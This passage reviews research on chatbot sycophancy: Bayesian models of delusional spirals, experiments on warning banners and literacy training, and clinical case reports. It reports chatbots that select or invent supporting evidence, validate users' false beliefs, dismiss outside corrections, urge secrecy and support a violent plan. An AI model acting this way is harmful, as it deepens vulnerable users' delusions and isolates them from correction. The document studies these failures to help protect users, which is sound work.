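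The user starts out 50 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. In each round she states an answer with a probability equal to her belief in it, so if she is 70 per cent sure of an answer, she states it 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot has two new pieces of data and replies with one. With probability π, it picks the one that will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks at random. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues call the conversation a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

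A naive user in this model assumes the chatbot picks every reply at random. If the chatbot can also invent data, the rate of catastrophic spirals rises with π and reaches one half when π is 1. At that point the chatbot is fully sycophantic and supports whatever the user says, so its replies contain no information about the truth. The view that gets ahead early usually wins, and it is false half the time. With an impartial chatbot, the rate cannot exceed about 1 per cent, because a Bayesian with correct assumptions has at most a one in 99 chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 on a falsehood.

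Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1. Preventing a chatbot from making false statements therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it can still omit relevant facts.

### How true facts can mislead

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a user keeps voicing a false belief to a truthful, fully sycophantic chatbot. In each round the chatbot has two facts to choose from. Each supports the belief with probability 0.4, but would do so with probability 0.6 if the belief were true. (These are the same odds as in the 60:40 version of the beads task.) The chatbot can show a supporting fact unless both facts go against the belief, so

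chance of showing support = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64

As with the beads, a naive user multiplies the odds on her belief by 1.5 after a supporting fact and divides them by 1.5 after a contrary one. In log-odds, her average movement per round is

0.64 × ln 1.5 − 0.36 × ln 1.5 = +0.114

After 40 rounds this adds up to 4.54, or odds of about 94 to 1, so on the average path she is 99 per cent sure of something false. About one user in 40 in her position would still lean towards the truth.

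Now take a user who knows how the chatbot chooses. She asks how often it could have found a supporting fact in either case. If her belief were true, the answer would be 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so a supporting fact raises the odds by only 0.84/0.64 = 1.31. A contrary fact means that the chatbot had nothing better to show, so it lowers the odds by 0.36/0.16 = 2.25. Her average movement is

0.64 × ln 1.31 − 0.36 × ln 2.25 = −0.118

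After 40 rounds she is about 99 per cent sure that the belief is false. Both users have read the same 40 facts.

Two facts per round is a small choice, and a chatbot that can search the web has far more. The same calculation with larger numbers gives:

| Facts to choose from | Chance of showing support | Naive user's movement per round | Informed user's movement per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −0.081 | −0.081 |
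| 2 | 64% | +0.114 | −0.118 |
| 3 | 78% | +0.230 | −0.124 |
| 5 | 92% | +0.342 | −0.092 |
| 10 | 99% | +0.401 | −0.019 |

When the chatbot has ten facts to choose from, the naive user is 99 per cent sure of the falsehood after about 12 rounds. The informed user is not misled, but she learns almost nothing, because the chatbot could find support for the belief whether or not it was true. She can protect herself by discounting what she reads, but she has to look elsewhere to find out whether the belief is true.

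The simplified case is harsher than the full model in one respect, because its user always voices the false view. In the full model she sometimes voices the true view, and a truthful chatbot then finds support for it 84 per cent of the time. With two facts per round, she tends to drift back towards the truth when she is less than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, and away from it when she is more sure. This threshold depends on the numbers chosen here, and it falls towards 50 per cent as the chatbot gets more facts to choose from. But it suggests that protection should be easier while a user still voices doubts, which is a reason to reach delusion-prone users early.

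### Knowing that the chatbot may be sycophantic

The informed user in the simplified case knows the chatbot's rule exactly. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a more realistic user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then infers π and the disputed fact together as the conversation goes on.

She does much better than the naive user at every level of sycophancy. But when the chatbot can invent data and π is between 0.1 and 0.5, her rate of catastrophic spirals is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The rate declines from about π = 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to notice and she stops trusting the replies. Occasional sycophancy is harder to detect, because a run of supportive replies could mean either that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right.

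If the chatbot must also stick to true statements, her rate of spiraling exceeds the baseline when π is 0.2 or higher. For this user, truthful chatbots cause more spirals than chatbots that can invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect statistically in real facts than in invented ones.

The remaining risk in each conversation is small. The one-in-99 limit applies to this user too, on average across all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues worry that even a small risk affects many people when a product has about a billion users. A more immediate worry is that real people who know about selection may not reason nearly this well.

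### A test with number sequences

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also models a rational user, who can have any number of hypotheses and tells the chatbot which one she currently favours. The chatbot generates examples of what she would expect to see if that hypothesis were right, and she mistakes them for independent evidence. Each user grows surer of her own hypothesis, but across many users the share who favour each one stays the same. If 30 users in 100 began by suspecting a plot, about 30 would end up convinced of it, whether or not there was one. This also explains Chandra's figure of one half, since those users began at 50 per cent.

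Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people online with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot (GPT-5.1) their current guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that obeyed the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by two", the sequence 8-10-12 would not reveal the mistake because it fits both rules, but 2-8-14 would because it fits only the true one.

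| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to validate them enthusiastically but not which sequences to show. This group found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time.

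The results for confidence are much firmer than those for discovering the rule. Contradicting people's guesses did not lead significantly more of them to the rule than confirming their guesses did, and it beat the uninstructed chatbot only narrowly, on a one-sided test. Random sequences clearly beat the uninstructed chatbot, but 16 per cent of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the most confused people dropped out, the advantage of random sequences is somewhat exaggerated. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody cared about the answer, so it tests the mechanism and not delusions.

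About seven in ten participants who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they lost their unjustified confidence. That would be a good result for someone in a spiral of reinforced false beliefs, and it is close to the goal of metacognitive training. Random sequences also worked better than deliberate contradiction, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. A user who asks a chatbot to play devil's advocate may therefore gain less than one who finds evidence that doesn't depend on their own opinion.

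### Whether people allow for selection

Chandra's informed user corrects for selection perfectly. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and numbers from the other side only if needed to bring the total shown to at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

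In one round, people who had guessed "above" could see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate was 110. The median answer was 110 in a comparison group who saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers, and 120 among those who had to remember the hidden numbers.

Over all the rounds, people's errors were about half as large as they would have been if they had ignored the hidden numbers completely. But few individuals made half a correction, and 87 per cent of those who answered consistently corrected either fully or not at all. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence of this neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

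Telling Enke's participants the right answer after each round did not help, but a short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut neglect of those numbers by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the missing evidence doesn't come to mind. Neglect also increased when the arithmetic was harder, apparently because it took up people's attention, and a long, detailed conversation might do the same. Metacognitive training relies partly on showing patients that their first answer was wrong. Enke's results suggest that this would not be enough here, although a trainer also explains the mistake, which Enke's feedback did not.

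A user may learn how a chatbot selects evidence only after months of reading its replies. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) offers some hope that this is not too late. In one experiment, 281 participants saw 12 small birds from an island, all with an invented substance in their blood, and judged whether other animals had it too. Some learned that the robot collecting the animals could pick up only small birds, so the lack of other animals was no evidence about whether they had the substance. Others learned that the robot collected any animal with the substance, so the lack of other animals suggested that only small birds had it. People drew the appropriate conclusions whether they heard about the robot before or after seeing the birds. In two further experiments, people also revised their conclusions when the researchers told them that the original explanation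 was wrong.

An earlier study with less familiar material found that explanations given afterwards had little effect, so the ability may depend on how well people understand the subject. Participants also had no self-respect at stake in the task about birds. Still, rereading old conversations and asking which replies the chatbot would have given anyway seems a promising exercise for people who already suspect something went wrong.

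### What to teach instead

Advice to heavy chatbot users to collect more evidence should specify that it come from a source that does not adapt to what the user believes. The yellow card in metacognitive training could add a question about who or what chose the evidence and what was left out.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, show mathematically how paying attention to sources can make things worse. They describe a user's belief by its log-odds H, which is positive when she leans towards the delusion. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

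dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the chatbot's feedback, where a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. The second term pulls her back towards uncertainty with strength r. If a is below 2r, she settles back into uncertainty. If a is above 2r, uncertainty becomes unstable and she ends up firmly on one side or the other. Because a is a product, a user who stops responding to flattery can break the loop even if the chatbot doesn't change.

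Ghosh and colleagues then add evidence from cited sources, to which the user gives a weight k. Strong, genuine evidence can pull her out of a delusion. But if the chatbot picks sources to suit her, with a selectivity of b, the feedback becomes a + kb, so the loop gets stronger as she gives the citations more weight. Ghosh and colleagues assumed these equations and did not fit them to data, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

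They also suggest a test that would make a good exercise. The user starts several conversations about a question she is undecided on, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot finds evidence for both leanings, its evidence on that question is worth little. As in the exercises with misleading pictures, users would discover the problem for themselves.

Users may also reduce this selection by changing how they ask. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared 40 debatable questions with matching statements, such as "I am convinced that" followed by the claim. Across three models, questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored about 24 percentage points higher. Answers were also more sycophantic the surer the user sounded. Turning a statement into a question before answering worked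 better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and a separate model answered without seeing the user's opinion. The study tested single replies, graded by other models. In a long conversation, or with memory switched on, a neutral question would come too late to hide the user's opinion.

An independent source is safer, but checking one occasionally may not be enough. In the simplified case with two facts per round, each chatbot reply moves a naive user 0.114 towards the falsehood, while a fact that someone else picks at random moves her back by 0.081. One outside fact for every reply would therefore slow the drift but not stop it. A physicist's verdict that is 20 times more likely if the theory is wrong than if it is right would cancel about 26 rounds. But it would be better for her to stop counting the chatbot's replies as evidence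 at all.

She also has to keep the outside evidence away from the chatbot. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed believed that the chatbot was conscious, and brought it articles and accounts from personal contacts that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". Someone who accepts that can treat any further outside objection as part of the suppression. A rule such as "show the evidence to a friend before you show it to the chatbot" would address this.

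### What the models leave out

The user in Chandra's model has no feelings, never gets tired and talks to nobody else. In reported cases, people have often lost sleep and withdrawn from friends. The model may understate the danger, because sleep loss could impair their reasoning and isolation removes the independent evidence that would correct them. It may also overstate the danger, because most people have relatives or colleagues who would object long before the hundredth round. The models also treat replies only as evidence, so they leave out praise and affection, which can keep someone talking without giving them a reason to believe anything.

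The starting point of 50 per cent is also high for an outlandish idea. If a user thought at first that there was a one in 1,000 chance that she had overturned physics, but kept raising it anyway, she would need about 100 rounds instead of 40 to become 99 per cent sure in the simplified case. Such initial doubt gives little protection to someone who exchanges thousands of messages with a chatbot.

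These analyses show that a spiral can occur without faulty reasoning, but they do not show that reasoning is sound in actual cases. Patients with psychosis may well jump to conclusions and also rely on evidence the chatbot has selected. Training them not to jump to conclusions would address only the first problem. A patient who learned to gather more evidence before deciding, but got it from the same chatbot, could end up more convinced than before.

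## Experiments that warn or train chatbot users

The cheapest protection would be to tell users that a chatbot tends to agree with them and may select evidence that supports their views. A line above the chat or a short course could do this without a therapist. No experiment appears to have tested either method on people with delusions or on users prone to them. The closest experiments tested warnings and lessons on adults recruited online and on school students, and nearly all measured the effect immediately afterwards.

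### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat throughout. A third saw a warning that the chatbot may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

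The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. They also made people see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But compared with no banner, neither warning significantly reduced people's certainty that they had been in the right (differences of −0.08 and −0.09) or increased their willingness to repair the relationship.

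Researchers had seen something similar with misinformation. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) tested inoculation, which warns people about false claims and refutes them in advance. Inoculation steered people away from unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation itself. People can apparently distrust a source and still be influenced by it.

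The banner result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to call a label ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. The intervals for the two sycophancy warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20 on the sense of being right, so neither warning met that rule. If the true effect were 0.08, a study of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. The study also had no group with a non-sycophantic chatbot, so it is unclear how much of sycophancy's influence an effect of 0.08 would remove.

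### A warning about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a warning of fewer than 60 words. Participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

In two experiments, 3,208 Americans rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that was trying to change it, and then rated it again. The first experiment was about housing policy, and the second about one of 15 other political questions, such as the minimum wage. Overall, a warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95% confidence interval 37 to 60). It did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

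The effect looks smaller when measured in points. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points in the chatbot's direction, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 48 per cent figure is an average of percentages calculated separately for each topic and type of argument, which weights the results differently. Some participants may also have reported less change because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The housing experiment partly guarded against this by also asking participants to decide where to donate $100.

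### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differed in at least four ways:

| | Banner experiment | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Side the chatbot took | The user's own | Usually the opposite of the user's |
| Subject | The user's behaviour in a personal conflict | Housing policy or another political question |
| Content of the warning | The chatbot may agree with users who are wrong | The chatbot may have other motives and show one side |
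| When researchers measured the outcome | After the chat only | Before and after the chat |

The most obvious explanation is whose side the chatbot takes. People can discount arguments against their opinion without changing their minds, but discounting flattery means giving up a pleasant conclusion. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving people the same warning about two chatbots, one that agrees with them and one that disagrees.

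The closest evidence comes from Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions. Orchinik and Rand's experiments were also about politics, so the failure of warnings here suggests that which side the chatbot takes matters more than whether a belief is about politics or oneself. However, overconfidence and a change of opinion are different outcomes. Earlier research on persuasion is mixed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites one study in which chatbots that shared the user's values were more persuasive, and another in which deceptive arguments worked especially well on people whose beliefs they contradicted.

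Alternatively, people may resist when they know about a motive. Unlike a persuasive chatbot, which has an assigned goal, a sycophantic one has only a trained tendency to please. Orchinik and Rand tested part of this idea in their second experiment by telling some of the warned participants which way the chatbot would argue. This more specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, not significantly different from the 3.2 points for the general warning alone. Knowing the chatbot's specific aim therefore seems to add little. But the general warning already mentioned motives, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning that didn't mention them would have worked.

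The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. In a study of political attitudes by Steve Rathje and his colleagues, one-sided facts from sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. If that also holds for personal conflicts, the banners warned people about validation when one-sided facts did more harm. Orchinik and Rand's warning did mention one-sided information. A simple way to test whether the wording matters would be to show both warnings to users of the same sycophantic chatbot.

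Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations but tested none of them. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which a warning does not change. People may think the warning applies to others but not to them. Or the warning may make people wrongly think they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more. The first explanation has some indirect support, because the banners did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt.

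The experiments may also conflict less than they seem. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is only a guess, then 2.1 points is 0.08 standard deviations, the same size as one banner's non-significant effect. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they knew each person's starting opinion, which let them remove much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the sense of being right once, with a single seven-point question. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it, since the banners had no consistent effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

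### Lessons in how chatbots work

Longer teaching has had mixed results. In the smallest study, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 Estonian school students read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, while 17 others received only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers beside them, four of which were wrong. Students who had read the full text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, against 56 per cent in the comparison group, but the difference was not significant. The students who had read the full text also rejected significantly more of the right answers (37 per cent, against 19 per cent).

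Students who took longer to decide rejected more of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. This is only a correlation in 36 people, but it suggests that slowing down may make users more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT produced its answers without any information about the students' views, so the study tested reliance on ordinary errors, not on flattery.

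An interactive lesson tested in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did better. Participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and then chose between two acceptable replies and saw a score showing which one the training rewarded. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to get each participant to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

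Among the 274 participants, those who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded. For example, if half of the comparison group was persuaded, about 37 per cent of the players would be. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the difference. However, players were somewhat less likely to give to the charity, so the game may not have taught them to distinguish good requests from bad ones.

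Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils at a French middle school. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. When they had used a vague prompt that was likely to get a poor answer, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether an answer was correct. However, each class attended or missed the workshop as a group, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

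The workshop did not cover sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources, which limits its relevance to delusional spirals, since asking the same chatbot more follow-up questions could make them worse. Pupils' own ratings of their metacognitive skills did not reliably predict what they did, so a programme for chatbot users would need to measure whether they check a claim, not just ask whether they usually do.

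*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested the lesson closest to metacognitive training. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness for survival in imagined emergencies, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before their lesson and twice after it. Everyone learned that chatbots can be sycophantic. One group then learned to write clearer prompts, while the other learned to watch for agreement from the chatbot and bias in themselves, to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence.

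After the second kind of lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26 relative to the other group). But it repeated wrong items somewhere in its list about as often as before. For example, if a user had wrongly ranked a radio third, the chatbot might now rank it fifth. The lesson did not significantly improve users' final rankings.

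The drop in copying may also be partly due to chance. On a related measure, the chatbot had matched the order of users' wrong items more closely in the trained group before the lesson, and an unusually high starting level tends to fall anyway. Koyuturk and colleagues suspect that some of the copying comes from a language model's tendency to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, rather than from sycophancy. If so, a user needs to keep the belief out of the conversation, because once it is there, the model tends to reuse it even if the user then asks for criticism.

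People might learn more from being misled than from an explanation, which is also the idea behind the puzzles in metacognitive training. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a course in which learners encounter a chatbot's errors and flattery in tasks with gradually rising stakes, from creative work to factual questions to personal ones. Komissarov supports the course only with informal classroom observations and describes the approach as untested for AI.

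### What a programme for users could contain

The experiments and the therapy trials suggest six exercises. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on people whose false beliefs a chatbot has strengthened, so none counts as tested. "Partly tested" means that researchers have tried something similar but measured a different outcome.

| Exercise | What the user does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Play the trainer | Picks between pairs of replies and sees why agreeable ones win | Partly tested |
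| Rate conviction | Writes down a figure from 0 to 100 before and after a long chat | Untested as protection |
| Ask for the opposite case | Opens a new session, with memory off, and asks for the best arguments against the idea | Partly tested |
| Make it a stranger's idea | Describes the idea as somebody else's and asks for an assessment | Partly tested |
| Show it to a person | Takes the idea to someone chosen in advance before discussing it further with the chatbot | Untested |
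| Limit night use | Stops chatting at a fixed hour | Untested |

Fan and colleagues tested a version of the first exercise as protection against persuasion. It would be simple to adapt to sycophancy, because the final stage already shows how a chatbot's training rewards one acceptable reply over another. Users could see replies to an invented person's theory and guess which one raters preferred. As in group metacognitive training, users would not have to discuss their own beliefs at the start.

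Rating conviction is unlikely to help on its own. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, everyone rated their opinion before and after the chat, and people who saw no warning still changed their minds. Participants in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle rated their confidence in every round and still became more confident when the chatbot confirmed their guesses. *Conversational Inoculation to enhance resistance to misinformation* describes an experiment in which 61 people also rated their certainty before each lesson, but people in every condition did this, so the experiment cannot show whether the rating helped.

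A rating might be more useful if users had to justify any increase in confidence with something they had learned outside the chatbot. Suppose the man who suspects his colleagues is 40 per cent sure before a chat and 65 per cent sure afterwards. If he could not name anything he had learned elsewhere, he would go back to 40. This rule would make him notice what changed his mind, and it could prompt him to look for other sources of information.

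Asking for the opposite case has more evidence behind it, though the results are mixed. In the number puzzle, contradicting people's guesses made them less confident but did not clearly help them find the right answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that people who talked to an objective chatbot were more likely than users of an ordinary one to lose confidence in an opinion, but no more likely to change it, though losing confidence would already be progress for someone in a spiral.

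The session needs to be new, because an old one contains the earlier agreement. Memory should also be off. The technology website i-SCOOP describes a Penn State University study in which memory of past conversations and user profiles significantly increased sycophancy.

Users who rely on a chatbot for counterarguments may not learn to produce their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a four-week study in which an AI helped people recognise false claims during conversations, but their accuracy at judging new claims without it declined over the four weeks. Users might therefore benefit from writing down their own objections before they ask for the chatbot's.

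The evidence for presenting the idea as a stranger's comes from tests of chatbots rather than users. Dubois and colleagues found that models were less sycophantic when they did not know the user's opinion. In its summary of the work, UK AISI, the institute that carried out the study, adds that "I believe" drew more sycophancy than "the user believes". It also reports that models were more sycophantic about hobbies and social relationships than about medical or mental health topics. A suspicion about colleagues would probably count as a relationship topic, at least until the user described it as a symptom. The study did not test ideas attributed to a stranger, or whether the more critical answers changed anyone's mind.

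Showing the idea to another person gives the user evidence that the chatbot did not choose. The user should name this person in advance, while relations are still good, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that this exercise may become harder the longer someone uses a sycophantic chatbot. It may be enough for the person to ask what would show that the idea was wrong, without having to win an argument.

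A limit on night use would mainly protect sleep. Treating insomnia has had unclear effects on delusions, so the benefit may be small, but a limit is also a small burden. People who talk to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake would need an alternative, such as the phone numbers on the red card used in metacognitive training.

### Who would use it

Most chatbot users may not need such a programme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they leaned, and for some decisions they then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer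 together when they consulted the chatbot than when they decided without it.

A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but still left people no further apart than having no chatbot did. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users allow for the sycophancy they are used to and still learn something from the facts. That is more encouraging than Enke's finding that many people ignore evidence they cannot see. However, weekly use is far less than the thousands of messages in the logs of people in delusional spirals, and a share price forecast is rarely central to someone's life. The result supports offering a programme to people at higher risk rather than expecting it to benefit everyone.

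Heavy chatbot users may not want a less agreeable chatbot. Participants in Naveed and Fain's studies rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was more accurate under pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two studies in which users preferred sycophantic AI to systems that push back. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, enjoyed the extra-sycophantic version less and found it less useful, so the preference has limits. Still, many users will probably drop out of a programme that asks them to seek criticism after every long conversation. They might keep up one or two short exercises, at moments they choose beforehand, for longer than a daily routine.

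Loss of insight is harder to overcome. As a belief gets stronger, the user has less reason to do the exercises and can more easily dismiss the results. Someone who is certain that a chatbot is conscious may rate their conviction at 100 both before and after a chat, and if the chatbot disagrees in a new session, may take that as proof that the company has silenced it. PsyPost also reports that people in Rathje's experiments saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so even users without delusions may not notice the sycophancy. Goncalves and colleagues found that metacognitive training improved insight most in patients who started with little, but those patients had a trainer and had agreed to treatment.

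Users would therefore need to begin while they still have doubts. At that stage, they can agree to a fixed stopping time and a named friend without accepting that any of their beliefs is false. These measures may also be easier to keep to later than an exercise that requires users to question the belief, but it is unknown whether anyone would keep to them during a spiral.

Teaching people to doubt a chatbot could also make them reject good advice. Students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected correct answers more often after reading about ChatGPT's limitations, and a user whose false beliefs a chatbot is reinforcing might likewise reject its suggestion to sleep or see a doctor. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust, but they did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

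Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned hidden motives and manipulation, which could also give people prone to paranoia something new to fear. None of these experiments reports effects on paranoia. Until one does, it would be safer to tell such people that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is accurate and does not suggest that anyone is plotting against them.

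## Delivery by clinicians, families and peer groups

Exercises that people do alone depend on the person noticing that something is wrong, and don't help someone who is manic or has not slept for days. Clinicians can treat those conditions, but relatives, friends and former users often notice the problem first. There has been no trial of a course delivered by any of these people, so the evidence consists of case reports, studies of therapies for other delusions, professional opinion and accounts from one support group.

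### What a clinician can do that a course cannot

The most urgent task is to judge risk, because a person may act on a delusion and a chatbot may have helped to plan the act. Harvard Gazette describes a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and supported his plan. A clinician can ask what a patient intends to do about a belief, whether he has thought of suicide and what the chatbot told him about these. If the answers are alarming, the clinician can arrange hospital care.

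Mania, stimulant drugs and lack of sleep can all contribute to delusions. A psychiatrist can review the patient's drugs, treat the mania or psychosis and help restore sleep, so that training can start once the patient is able to use it.

The relationship with the therapist may help too, as befriending may have in the Feeling Safe trial. Patients who trust their therapist are also more likely to share embarrassing chat logs and listen to a second opinion on them.

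### Two patients and their chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood them well, although she had never used a chatbot.

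After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Some of her questions were routine, but others were about whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She continued through another sleepless night, giving it more details about him and asking for "magical realism energy". ChatGPT then listed traces of him online, said "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

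Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. According to the case history, her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, though in their abstract Pierre and colleagues write that she stopped the antipsychotic herself. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and told it to act as her therapist. Three months later, short of sleep after air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days without persistent delusions.

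Ms A's case counts against the idea that knowing how chatbots work is enough to protect someone. Pierre and colleagues still list better AI literacy among the preventive strategies worth studying, along with restoring sleep and taking breaks from devices. In a published reply, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, Jutla objects that such teaching shifts responsibility away from the product, which is a fair objection to relying on lessons alone. But metacognitive training teaches people to question their own conclusions, which is different from knowing how a model predicts words. The case report does not mention any such training.

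Too much changed at once before Ms A's relapse to tell what the chatbot contributed. She was no longer taking her antipsychotic, had resumed a stimulant and an antidepressant, was sleeping badly and had returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. A course that dealt only with the chatbot's replies would not have addressed most of what preceded the relapse.

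The other patient had fewer obvious risk factors. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He was writing his master's thesis, had injured his foot and had illness in the family. Three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He later said, "It felt as though it knew me."

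Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement called "the Herd" that dated back to the beginning of the universe. He thought his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025, and he contacted several politicians about it. ChatGPT encouraged him, connected his ideas to world events, and urged him to keep them secret from people who did not understand him. After his family intervened, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward.

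He kept chatting on the ward, and ChatGPT kept confirming his beliefs. Staff gave him sedatives, including one injection against his will. They also prescribed an antipsychotic to take at home, but he never took it. He later said he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after leaving, he had no delusions and understood that he had been psychotic. After seven months, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

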